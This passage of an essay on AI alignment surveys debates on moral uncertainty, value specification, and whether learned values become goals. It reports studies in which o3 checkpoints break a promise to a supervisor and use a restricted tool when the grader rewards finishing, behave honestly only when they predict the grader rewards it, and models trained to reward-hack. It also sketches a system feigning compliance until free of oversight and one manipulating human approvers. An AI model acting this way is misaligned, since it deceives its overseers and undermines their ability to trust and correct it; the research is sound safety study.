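Suppose the system begins with the survey shares, and a new argument requires at least 40 per cent confidence in consequentialism. The rule raises consequentialism from 21.4 per cent to the required minimum of 40 and shrinks the others in proportion, to 15.0 per cent for deontology, 19.1 for virtue ethics and 25.8 for everything else. The quantity above is then 0.13 bits, which is how much the argument has added.

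The rule does not determine which arguments should prompt such a response. A philosopher would still have to decide whether the argument justified 40 per cent rather than 25. The result also depends on the starting confidence and on which views are on the list. The proposal leaves "moral data" vague so that it can include preferences, expressions of suffering, thought experiments and studies of consciousness.

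The proposal's larger aim is to avoid needing a final answer. The system would protect a minimum level of welfare and the institutions people need to keep arguing about morality, while leaving most of the arguing to them. People might agree more easily on these conditions than on a complete theory. But the conditions also have moral content, a point acknowledged in the proposal, and somebody would have to decide how high to set the minimum and who is entitled to it.

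### Asking nearly all philosophers for approval

Philosophers' objections could also be used to limit what an AI system does. One suggestion from online discussions is to list nearly all philosophers, along with other intellectuals and members of the public, and forbid the system to do anything that any of them would oppose if fully informed. The person who suggested this accepted that it would be a severe restriction, but thought that anything it still allowed would be clearly good, and that no philosopher would object to curing a disease, for example.

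One objection to requiring philosophers' unanimous approval is that it would block almost every plan. In the PhilPapers survey, 19 per cent of respondents thought human genetic engineering impermissible, so a cure that worked by editing embryos would probably fail. Even if each of 1,785 philosophers independently had only a 1 per cent chance of opposing a plan, the chance that none of them would oppose it would be about 1 in 60 million. Requiring 95 per cent approval instead would help when objections are rare, but not when philosophers are divided. The only answer in the survey to reach 95 per cent was that some adult humans are conscious.

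When the system cannot get approval it does nothing, which also has consequences. About 63 per cent of philosophers would divert the trolley and 13 per cent would not. If any one philosopher could block an action, the system would leave five people to die, although most of the philosophers would have saved them. Such a veto also provides little information. If only one plan in a hundred passes, each decision carries about 0.08 bits on average.

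A smaller list would make deadlock less likely. If each of 30 philosophers had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a plan, about 74 per cent of plans would pass. But whoever chose the 30 could settle many questions in advance by leaving out likely objectors. Drawing names from the PhilPapers respondents would not be neutral either. About 80 per cent described themselves as analytic philosophers, 67 per cent accepted or leaned towards atheism, and the survey included no questions from non-Western traditions.

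The system might also influence the vote. Schwitzgebel and Cushman changed philosophers' answers just by changing the order of two cases, and a capable system that optimised for approval could choose the order, the wording and the facts to emphasise. Requiring the philosophers to be fully informed does not prevent this. Nobody can tell them everything, so the system would have to choose what to tell them or predict what they would think if they knew everything. If it predicted their views, the philosophers would no longer be checking the system. Their actual votes could still be a useful safeguard for a few irreversible decisions, as long as waiting is safe and somebody other than the system presents the case.

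### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argues that a good long-term future depends on correctly answering many very hard philosophical questions. Whether AI systems could be conscious may be one of them. In the PhilPapers survey, 39 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27 per cent rejected or leaned against it. A civilisation that got this wrong might create billions of suffering machines, or give most of its resources to machines that felt nothing.

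Wei Dai lists five ways in which things might go well:

- People answer the important questions in advance and program in the answers.
- They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
- The system learns philosophical reasoning from people.
- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress before settling space, and people spend thousands or even millions of years thinking.
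- AI systems remain under their users' control and keep them safe while some of them work on philosophy.

Each seems likely to fail somewhere because of competition, poor coordination or people's own weaknesses. For example, a system might corrupt its users' values with persuasive but bad arguments.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was most optimistic about the last of these. He thought careful overseers could work on the hard questions with a system they could correct, and postpone any question that might corrupt them. Wei Dai replied that researchers can check a scientific theory by experiment but have no comparable way to check philosophy. If people don't understand what makes philosophical reasoning good, they may not be able to tell whether the system is helping or misleading them.

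Another commenter asked whether a fairly good future might need far fewer answers than the best possible one. People have built tolerable societies without agreeing on a moral theory, which supports this idea. Wei Dai agreed there was a significant chance of getting lucky in this way, but thought it unwise to depend on it. The possibility is less reassuring if many of the remaining mistakes would be both enormous and permanent.

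AI systems might also turn out to be better philosophers than people. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* discusses this possibility and describes a proposal by Carl Shulman to build several very capable systems that form their beliefs in different ways, and test them on questions with answers that people can check. People would then put the philosophical questions to whichever system did best. This would at least partly meet Wei Dai's objection about experiments, if success on checkable questions carries over to philosophical ones. The studies of human philosophers are a reason for caution, because philosophers have done unusually well on tricky mathematical problems but have been no better than other people at resisting the effects of wording on moral judgement. An essay by an Anthropic employee, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, adds that ethics may be even harder to evaluate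 than other conceptual research, and may be partly specific to humans rather than objectively correct.

### Whether evolution undermines the answers

Suppose you learn that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief may still be true, and one species does grow there, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Dale and Saad use this example to explain evolutionary debunking arguments, which claim that natural selection shaped many human values without regard to whether they were morally true. If so, people's moral convictions may be no better supported than the belief about baobabs.

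If moral intuitions have no connection with moral truth, even a million of them carry no information about it, and philosophers could not fix this by reasoning carefully from the same intuitions. This could be a serious problem for a programmer who wants to know what is objectively good. A programmer who wants a system to serve human values, whatever their origin, loses much less, because people's answers would still carry information about what they value.

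Dale and Saad argue that he cannot ignore the problem entirely, because people may want to revise their values in light of evidence about where those values came from. One philosopher they cite argues that the habit of ranking humans above other animals grew out of tribalism. Somebody who accepted this might give up the habit, and her idealised values would then differ from her stated ones.

Critics reply that the argument would also cast doubt on science, including the science of evolution, because evolution shaped the abilities people use to do it. A defender can answer that seeing snakes where there are snakes helps people survive, whereas knowing moral truths might not. A more promising reply is that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. Evolution would then have helped to shape the moral facts as well as people's beliefs about them, and there would be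 no reason to expect the two to differ. Dale and Saad object that this theory of morality is itself a philosophical belief that evolution might have distorted, and that some versions would still let evolutionary findings overturn particular moral claims. Still, the reply greatly weakens the most sweeping version of the argument.

Even a bad argument of this kind might change an AI system's values. Dale and Saad think it safer for a system to respond too little than too much, because people can correct a system that keeps a mistaken value more easily than one that has already acted on a disastrous new one. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. To test this, they suggest giving three copies of GPT-4 the outlooks of a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. In a made-up scenario, the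 copies would see evidence that evolution explains the belief that early death is bad, then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would pass the test if at least one copy voted against the killing.

This is easier to arrange than approval from nearly all philosophers, and the members could vote in seconds. But both approaches work only if doing nothing is safe, which Dale and Saad admit is not true in combat or on a motorway. Three copies of one model may also have the same blind spots, so the designers would have to make sure their outlooks really differ.

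## The short program that asks someone what is good

### Barnett's argument

Dale and Saad can propose a vote among copies of GPT-4 only because a program can ask a language model about right and wrong and get a sensible reply. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, took this ability as evidence that part of alignment is easier than MIRI's researchers had thought. His argument goes roughly like this:

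1. MIRI's researchers held that a value specification would be hard to produce, largely because human values are complex.
2. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and gives its verdict openly when asked.
3. A few lines of code can send an outcome to such a model and return the verdict.
4. So people have, or will soon have, an adequate value specification, and this part of alignment is easier than MIRI's researchers expected.

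Barnett supported the claim about MIRI with stories its researchers had told. In one by Yudkowsky, a man wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the machine granting the wish throws her out of it. In a talk by Soares, Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI because the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. But GPT-4 usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and Barnett expected its successors to have no serious trouble with the cauldron task.

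He cared that the answers were stated openly, because a system could represent human values very well and still be useless as a specification if it gave dishonest answers or none. GPT-4 produced a verdict that a program could read and use.

Barnett used "adequate" to mean about as good as a person. Idealised values would set a higher standard, but he thought the story of the burning building was about judgements that any ordinary son would make. He was willing to consider betting with anyone who doubted that AI systems would soon make such judgements as reliably as people.

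A reader who posts as Linch put the argument another way. If someone in 2000 had learned that a 100-line Python program could specify human values perfectly, they should have concluded that human values weren't so complex after all. In 2023 people had something similar, except that the answer was in GPT-4's weights rather than in the 100 lines, and it was only about as good as one from a person at the 85th percentile. Barnett first called this a largely accurate summary. He later said that the simplicity of values wasn't his main point, and that it mattered more to have an explicit representation of them that developers could easily use in training.

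He thought a good reward model, together with a separate solution to the problem of motivation, would bring developers close to an aligned system of roughly human ability. A superintelligent system would need more, partly because hard optimisation might exploit errors in a human-level specification. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, that MIRI had expected AI systems to be unable to understand those values, or that alignment was easy.

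### Description length when a model is available

The program Barnett had in mind could be a single line of Python:

`def value(outcome): return float(ask("From 0 to 100, how good is this outcome? " + outcome))`

Here `ask` sends a question to a language model and returns its reply. The line has 92 characters, or 736 bits at eight bits per character. The line runs in seconds and is less than half as long as Yudkowsky's imaginary machine that re-runs evolution.

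It can be this short because the model does nearly all the work. The relevant measure is therefore the conditional description length of human values. If M is the model, then

K(V, e, T | M) = length in bits of the shortest program that, with M available, ranks outcomes as V does, with error at most e, in at most T steps

Setting aside the error and the running time, the conditional and unconditional lengths are related by

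K(V | M) ≤ K(V) ≤ K(V | M) + K(M) + c

The left inequality holds because a program can ignore the model. The right one holds because a program could include a complete copy of the model and run the short program on it, with only a few more instructions, c. For a model of 64 billion bits, the copy and the line of Python together take 64 billion bits plus a few hundred.

So the short program does not show that human values are simple, and it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's complexity-of-value thesis, which excludes programs that ask somebody else. A program that included the model's weights would meet that condition, but it would no longer be short. Unlike in 2000, nobody has to write those billions of bits by hand, because training produces them from text that people had already written for other reasons.

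The 736 bits are also an upper limit only when the error, e, is at least as large as the model's own. If the model's answers are wrong in some important class of cases, a better ranking may need a longer program, possibly a much longer one.

### Measuring what a model leaves to be said

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of quantity for ordinary tasks in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. According to this hypothesis, a language model acquires almost all its knowledge while learning to predict text, and later training mostly draws out that knowledge. "Alignment" here means only fitting a model to a task.

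They define a task by its possible inputs and outputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring the output. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of task A at performance δ, given model M, is then

C(A, δ | M) = length in bits of the shortest program that uses M and has an average score of at least δ on A

Vergara-Browne and colleagues could only find upper limits on this number, by building programs that worked. Some programs put instructions or a few worked examples before each question. Others contained either examples for training the model further before it answered or a small set of additional weights. They used the model itself to compress the text, since a model needs few bits to encode a passage that it predicts well.

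The experiments used three open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). The tasks were school mathematics problems, translation from English to French, and following instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lower case.

Models that had only learned to predict text solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, most of it the Python script, raised the larger Olmo3 model's score to 72.2 per cent. A program of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, raised it to 78.4 per cent. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3 model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale of similarity to a human translation.

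The best results sometimes took far more bits. SmolLM3's performance on the mathematics problems kept improving until about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the model itself. The smaller Olmo3 model needed 5 million bits for its best result in mathematics and 25 million for instructions.

After post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits gave hardly any further improvement. That is less than a page of text. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe it as less than a kilobyte, but it is 1.25 kilobytes.

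It would be convenient if human values behaved the same way. At 0.40 bits per comparison, one person could supply 10,000 bits in about ten weeks and 1.2 million bits in 25 years.

But these lengths leave out the data already used to train the model. Olmo3's developers used about 180 gigabytes of data in post-training, including training data for both the mathematics and the instructions, so the model already contained part of what a short program would otherwise have supplied. The lengths also leave out the search for a program that worked, and in mathematics the researchers could draw on 395,000 training examples for that search.

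A programmer could not search in the same way for a short program that ranks all outcomes. Anyone can check whether a sum is right or a reply contains a capital letter, and so can tell whether a program for either task works. But the programmer has no rule that correctly scores every answer about values. He could test programs against people's verdicts on a sample of outcomes, but then he would inherit their systematic errors, and many short programs could match the sample yet rank other outcomes differently.

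The scores in these experiments are also averages over ordinary inputs. A ranking of all outcomes has to cover some that nobody has described, including those that only a very capable system could bring about. A system that acts on the ranking will look for the outcomes at the top, so an error there can matter a great deal even if it barely affects the average. A score of 78.4 per cent is respectable in mathematics but would be alarming for deciding which plans to carry out. Even the largest programs in the study did not improve much on that score, and the researchers suspect a further gain would take considerably more information.

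### The telephone

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that the complexity of values makes it harder to get the right thing into a system's preferences, because a complicated target is easier to miss than a single bit. He wrote that complexity does not make it hard for a capable system to predict what people would approve of, and that he had never thought it did. Another reader then offered a deliberately crude version of each side. One side said that values are a small target, so no system will come to care about them by chance. The other said that a very short message, an instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good, now points roughly at human values. Barnett thought this described the discussion, and his own part in it, reasonably well.

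Rob Bensinger answered that an instruction to "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short. An instruction to call the local moral philosopher, or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is equally short. Nobody thinks any of these calls solves part of the alignment problem, so someone who finds GPT-4 encouraging has to explain how it helps in a way that the calls don't.

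In Python, the programmer could keep the line above and rewrite `ask` to dial a phone number and transcribe the reply. A particular ten-digit number would add about 33 bits. Somebody could have written this program decades before GPT-4, and it would have answered questions about burning buildings and flooded rooms well, but it would not have made a superintelligent system safe.

This is a good objection to any argument that starts from the length of the program. The number of bits it takes to mention human values is very weak evidence of how hard it is to make a system act on them. A short value function is convenient only if developers know how to build a planner that does whatever the function ranks highest.

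However, the comparison leaves much of Barnett's argument intact, because it doesn't show that GPT-4's verdicts are poor or that the program isn't a value specification in his sense. If a specification only has to return verdicts about as good as an ordinary person's, the telephone program is one too, though it is slow. People would then always have had an adequate specification, which is awkward for anyone who had presented specification as a major obstacle.

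Soares accepted part of this. He wrote that learning values was not especially hard, assuming indirection worked, meaning that a system could be told to find out what is good from some other source. He thought the hard part of learning values was getting the indirection right, and that most of the alignment problem was how to aim a system at anything at all. He said he had usually started with the fragility of values because most audiences needed to hear that first.

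GPT-4's common sense should also make researchers slightly less worried, since they would have been more worried if it had kept recommending that people throw their mothers out of windows. The question is how much less. Bensinger asked for specific ways a good grasp of language would help control a superintelligent system. One answer was to make systems think in written English, so that people could read their reasoning. Bensinger agreed that language models opened up research directions of this kind, and MIRI had tried one itself, but he didn't think they solved a major part of the problem.

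### Whether a model is better than a person on the line

Several people thought the telephone was a bad comparison. In the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, one said that calling a person fails mainly because people are less intelligent than the system they would be trying to control. Another said that a language model is more like someone as clever as the system and connected directly to its thoughts. A person on the telephone would lack the background to a decision, could not absorb all of it, and would be too slow to consult about everything.

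The point about speed is clearly right, and the advantage is large. Suppose developers want a million verdicts to train a system. One person giving a verdict a minute would need more than eight working years. A thousand copies of a model, each taking a second per verdict, would need about 17 minutes. Developers already use reward models this way, and no telephone service could replace them. Barnett later emphasised this advantage.

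A language model also has an advantage when a judgement requires a lot of context. A plan to reorganise a hospital might run to 1,000 pages, or half a million words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 33 hours to finish it, and might by then have forgotten parts of it. A language model can process it in minutes, though it may still miss what matters.

The point about intelligence is harder to assess. Barnett's standard was the judgement of an ordinary person, so a planner much more capable than people would also be much more capable than a judge that only met his standard. The person and the model would then have much the same difficulty judging the planner. To avoid this, the judge would have to become more capable along with the planner, and the simplest way to do that would be to make it part of the same network.

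A shared network would give the judge access to everything the planner had worked out, but it wouldn't make the planner follow the judge, just as knowing the tax code doesn't make an accountant obey it. Combining the two would also make the judge less useful as a second opinion, because the same mistake about the hospital could affect both the plan and the verdict on it.

The same critic noted that even Yudkowsky gave some chance of a good result if people increased human intelligence directly. That seems to support the other side. A woman with enhanced intelligence would be safer because her own values would determine what she does, whereas a person on the telephone only gives advice, which the system can ignore.

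A better argument for the model is that it acquires concepts of human values while developers are still building it, so they may be able to find a concept in the network and use it. They can't do this with a person's concepts, however many calls they make. On the older picture, developers would assemble a reasoning machine from parts that contained nothing about human values. The machine would work out what people valued only after it was switched on, too late for developers to use that knowledge in its design. The commenter who described this difference admitted that networks were still hard to read or steer, but the concepts were at least there to work with, which the older picture had not led people to expect.

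A programmer can also make the verdict binding by writing a program that discards every plan that scores below 90. This would work whether the scores came from a model or over the telephone, provided that the planner couldn't alter the program. But a plan could still score 95 by misleading the judge.

### What a pointer picks out

How long a pointer must be depends on the system that interprets it. A ten-digit telephone number is enough to reach someone only because a telephone exchange turns it into a connection.

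The idea of pointing at human values is older than language models. A 2017 article on value identification suggested that a procedure for working out the right values from evidence could be much shorter than the values themselves, but noted that nobody had yet produced a formal proposal of this kind that survived criticism.

Bensinger explained one of the difficulties in an earlier essay. Developers might want to tell a young AI system to adopt friendly values once it was clever enough to understand them. But they would have to write that instruction in code, and there was no "ghost in the machine" to know what they meant. Language models have reduced this difficulty, since a program can now take an English sentence and usually respond to its intended meaning.

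Trott (2024), in *Alignment*, proposed training a very good language model on text and giving it the goal of doing what a chosen person would have wanted after careful thought. The instruction specifies the person as they were before the system became superintelligent, so that the system can't satisfy it by changing the person's mind. Trott expected a more capable system to understand the instruction better and so follow it more faithfully.

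One reader objected that a model trained only to predict text would continue the sentence with whatever was likely to come after it on the internet, rather than follow it as an instruction. If a text begins "Notes From a Prompt Factory", the most likely continuation is a short story, and a better model will be more certain of this. The same model could give a correct proof that there are infinitely many primes, because the internet is full of correct proofs. Asked for the blueprints of a working fusion power station, it should predict fictional or mistaken ones, because in the reader's view nobody yet knew how to build one. The considered wishes of a person advised by a superintelligent machine seem closer to the blueprints than to the proof.

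Trott replied that you could equally describe a human as a clump of molecules following physical laws, and yet people have goals. The reader answered that a faithful simulation of the molecules would show somebody picking an apple, whereas a faithful continuation of the text would show only what people write after such a sentence. This is a strong objection to using a text predictor with no further training. It's weaker against current assistants, which developers have trained to follow instructions. But then the sentence works because of that training, and its few hundred bits are only the last and smallest part of the specification.

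A pointer to human values can also pick out the wrong thing. Soares distinguished between pointing a superintelligent system at what people would find worth pursuing and pointing it at a language model's representation of that. He expected the second to turn out significantly worse, because small flaws in how the model represents human reflection would lead to large differences in the final goal. A program that telephones someone has an advantage here because it consults an actual person.

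Soares also suggested a test: train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines ought to do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with the idea of pointing at people's considered values rather than listing them. He thought the test was only loosely related to knowing what was worth pursuing, but success would show that a model could have a fairly deep thought about the problem without copying it.

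Better models also shorten the pointers to bad goals. Someone in the 2023 discussion joked that the program might end up asking GPT what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks is good. This adds 18 characters to the question, or about 18 bits at Shannon's rate of roughly one bit per character of English.

A more technical comment made the same point about training. If training favours goals that are simple to express in terms of the system's model of the world, the intended goal's chances depend on how much longer its pointer is than the pointers to its rivals. Suppose the intended goal takes 1,010 bits and an unwanted one takes 1,000. A better world model might reduce these to 110 and 100. If each extra bit halves a goal's chances, the unwanted goal is about 1,000 times as likely in both cases. Nobody knows the real lengths, and training may not follow such a rule, but the example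 shows why a shorter pointer to human values isn't encouraging by itself.

### Having the bits and aiming the system

A similar disagreement arose in the comments on a talk by Wentworth, who had described alignment partly as getting enough bits of information about human values. A commenter thought those bits were easy to get, since pointing a camera at almost anything or reading any page on the internet would supply some. The commenter thought the problem was that nobody knew how to use them to choose a system with a particular effect on the world.

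Wentworth suspected that they were the same problem. He argued that if people can't use their supposed information to narrow the search, they don't have information about what they are looking for.

The commenter replied that capacity is only an upper bound. It limits how many different messages a channel can carry, but doesn't guarantee that the receiver can use them. Suppose the programmer has an excellent telephone line to a wise woman who speaks only Hungarian, which he doesn't know. Her hundred-word answer might carry 500 bits, but he couldn't understand it without a translator, even over a better line.

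The commenter is right about the technical meaning of information. In Shannon's theory, the information that the woman's words carry about her opinions depends on how the two vary together, not on whether a particular listener understands her. But Wentworth's stricter usage is closer to what a programmer needs to count, because most of the bits in the answers he has received might be of no use to him.

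The gap between them is smaller if we separate bits about values from bits about the machines. Suppose the programmer can build 1,024 systems, each with a different aim, and exactly one has the aim he wants. If each design had a label stating its aim, ten bits about values would be enough to choose the right one. Without labels, he could have a complete and correct account of human values and still have 1,024 candidates. He would need ten more bits about the machines, which neither the wise woman nor a moral philosopher can supply by talking about what is good.

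Wentworth made nearly this point in a later reply. He observed that Shannon's formula measures an amount of information but doesn't account for what makes it information about one thing rather than another. He thought getting bits that were really about human values was harder than getting enough bits, and that the problem was much like making a mathematical objective inside a machine refer to something in the world.

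Wentworth studies natural abstractions, concepts that many different kinds of mind would form because of how the world is structured. Diamond might be one. The commenter then asked in what sense giving a system a goal would be a problem about human values if developers could express that goal entirely in such concepts. Wentworth agreed that it wouldn't be, and saw this as one of the idea's attractions. Developers who wanted a system to make diamonds would hardly need to ask anyone what is good, but they would still have to find out how to give it that goal.

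## Why a correct answer does not become a goal

A system may know exactly what a diamond is and make no effort to produce one. It may also know what is good without trying to bring it about, and examples from human life show where such knowledge can fail to motivate.

A person can represent a value without reporting it. A clerk may see that his firm's sales script frightens old people into buying insurance they don't need, but say nothing because he wants to keep his job.

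A person can also report a value without pursuing it. In a survey published in 2014, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that about 60 per cent of ethics professors rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, only 8 points below the 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy who said the same.

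Pursuing a value means making choices that depend on it. Someone who would have ordered the same vegetarian dinner whatever she thought about animals isn't acting on her view of them.

A language model that answers a moral question well has represented a value and reported it, but the answer doesn't show what the model's other choices depend on. In his reply to Barnett, Yudkowsky compared progress in predicting what people approve of to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them, but having them should not make anyone much more hopeful about building it. The comparison assumes that the remaining problem is very hard, and Bensinger tried to explain why.

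### How training treats beliefs and goals

Bensinger argued that reality "bites back" when an AI system has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. False beliefs lead to mistakes that hinder the system whatever it is trying to do. A flaw in reasoning that spoils its predictions about the economy will probably also spoil its predictions about stars, so training on almost any hard task tends to correct the flaw. But a system can care less about human welfare without being worse at astronomy.

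This means developers don't have to teach a system every belief. If they give it good habits of inference and some basic knowledge, it will work out the state of the world economy for itself. But if they want it to value a particular state of the economy, good reasoning will not supply that goal. Each detail of the goal has to come from something in training that favours it over others, which is why Bensinger, like Yudkowsky, thought complex values were harder to instil.

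His main example was a system whose developers want it to do several things, including playing Atari games well and maximising the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose they reward it whenever it makes diamonds. This could produce a system that wants diamonds, or one that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and has worked out that it will calculate more of them if it does what its developers want for now. Both systems would make diamonds and get the reward.

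The developers could try to tell them apart by watching what they do. The evidence from one action, in bits, is

log₂ (probability of the action given the diamond goal / probability of the action given the pi goal)

If the two systems always act alike, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so even a million observations provide no bits of evidence about which system the developers have built. In the same way, a million choices could not separate a person's wants from her skill. The systems will act differently once the one that wants digits of pi no longer needs its developers' approval.

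Bensinger saw further differences between goals and abilities. Practice at one Atari game tends to help with others, but it doesn't make a system care more about diamonds. A system with half the abilities it needs will keep failing at tasks that require the rest, which gives it a reason to learn them. If a system is meant to value diamonds but comes to value carbon atoms in general, nothing pushes it to learn the rest of the goal, and it might be satisfied with soot. Developers also can't correct the worst choices after seeing the results, because nobody would be left to mark down a plan that destroyed the world.

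The argument shows that training might fail to select the intended goal, but not how likely that is. The system that wants digits of pi has to work out each time that making diamonds will serve its purpose, while the one that wants diamonds can simply make them, and training might favour the more direct route. But almost any long-term goal would give a capable system a reason to do what training rewards, so the unintended goals that produce the rewarded behaviour may far outnumber the few goals that match what people value.

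### Three replies from the thread

One reader answered that reality affects training only through the score that developers choose. Training corrects a bad choice in the same way as a false prediction, so if half of the training examples are about doing the right thing, it will penalise wrong choices as much as wrong facts.

The reader also argued that a model with a half-learned value will go on to learn the rest. A model that has learned never to lie will lose points when it tells the Nazis where a family is hiding, so it will learn the exception. As its mistakes become smaller, the feedback becomes more detailed.

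This is a good reply about behaviour. Bensinger had already granted that training puts some pressure on a system's goals, but argued that a system can make a rewarded choice for the wrong reason. The reader also expected the answer that capable systems will meet problems unlike anything in their training. Their beliefs might also be wrong there, but a system that predicts rain and sees sunshine can correct itself. If it achieves a wrong goal, it may not observe anything that counts as an error.

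Another reply was that prediction and action are hard to separate in a language model. GPT-4 is useful because its prediction of what a helpful assistant would write is also its response to the user. A reward model that starts as a copy of a language model can also use what the original learned about people. Children, too, seem to learn morals partly by predicting how others will react and letting those predictions guide what they do. One commenter asked what evidence there was that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not share them.

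A sceptic replied with the case of a user who asks for the recipe for a dangerous chemical. Whether GPT-4 helps depends largely on whether its first word is "Sorry" or "Here", and it has to choose that word in a single pass through the network. The sceptic doubted that anything small enough to fit into one pass, alongside everything needed to understand the question, should be called motivation. This objection is much weaker for current models, which often write pages of reasoning before they answer or act. That gives them plenty of room to weigh reasons, and also to consider who will be marking the answer.

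A commenter who broadly agreed with MIRI conceded the most, saying that current models do care about people's preferences and that the difficulty was always getting powerful systems to care robustly. In the commenter's view, such a system must not care about competing things, such as the accuracy of its predictions. It must extend its concern correctly to new situations rather than merely seek approval, and that concern must hold up when the system searches very hard for the best option. The commenter would become more optimistic if developers could, without separate filters, make models that users couldn't talk out of their rules.

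The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what happens when scores and intentions diverge, and less about present chatbots. If Bensinger is right, a model's behaviour may follow the scores even while its stated judgements remain correct, and good test results will be weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't expect to be tested. His critics would expect training on good choices to carry over to unfamiliar situations, much as training on facts does. They would also expect a model that calls an act wrong to usually avoid it. Ordinary conversations can't settle this, because pleasing the grader and helping the user nearly always lead to the same reply.

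### Whose preference a model follows

Simple systems have long produced correct outputs for the wrong reasons. In one experiment, a program learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. Another program, which detected pneumonia in X-rays, had partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

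A language model could similarly learn to satisfy its grader, the program or model that scores its work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, measured this by changing that belief and checking whether the model's behaviour changed.

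They used several checkpoints, which are copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It aimed only at capability and included no safety training. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 fictional documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader gave higher marks to programs that used double quotation marks, while users preferred single ones. Another set reversed these preferences. The choice of quotation marks does not affect how the program runs.

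They then trained one copy of the checkpoint on each set and asked both copies to write code. The measure of reward-seeking was

gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

The documents have to include both preferences. A copy that had learned only about the grader's preference might use double quotes because it inferred that users liked them too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test and respond with whatever it thinks the tester wants.

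As training went on, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader when documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. This was the average result over 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the average gap changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to whatever they had read.

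In a further test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap | Information in one choice |
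|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.02 bits |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 0.50 bits |

The last column shows how much a programmer would learn from one choice about which set of documents the copy had read, if he began by thinking the two equally likely. He would learn almost nothing from the early checkpoint's choice and half a bit from the late one's, which is more than he learns about values from a typical human comparison.

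The gap matters more here than the rate of broken promises, because the late checkpoint broke its promise nearly 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, and the researchers suspect that the documents reminded both checkpoints of honesty in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes the same pattern in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

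These results support Bensinger's premise that training can reward the right behaviour without instilling the right goal. The late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it predicted the grader would reward, so a developer who saw only the 9 per cent figure might mistake it for a fairly honest model. The results are much weaker evidence against the view of the reader who said that training can penalise bad choices, because this run included no safety training.

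Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. They then tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack, or get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Similar training changed a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, far less.

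The trend found in o3 may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher who posts as vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less of this training than o3, which could explain the difference. Something particular to o3's tasks or graders could also have produced the trend.

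### Why reward-seeking might spread

In December 2026 researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their method, which Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls trait selection decomposition, separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

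A simplified calculation shows why variety in the training exercises could matter. Suppose each round of training multiplies the weight of every strategy that would have earned the reward by 1.1. A narrow trick, such as copying the sample output in one kind of exercise, starts with 10,000 times the weight of reasoning about the grader. After 100 rounds of that exercise, both have grown by a factor of about 14,000, so the trick is as far ahead as before. If the 100 rounds instead come from 100 different exercises, each with its own trick, each trick grows by a factor of only 1.1. Reasoning about the grader works in all of them, so it grows by a factor of about 14,000 and overtakes every trick.

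*Physics of RL*, an earlier study of a toy model, similarly concluded that enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it was at the start.

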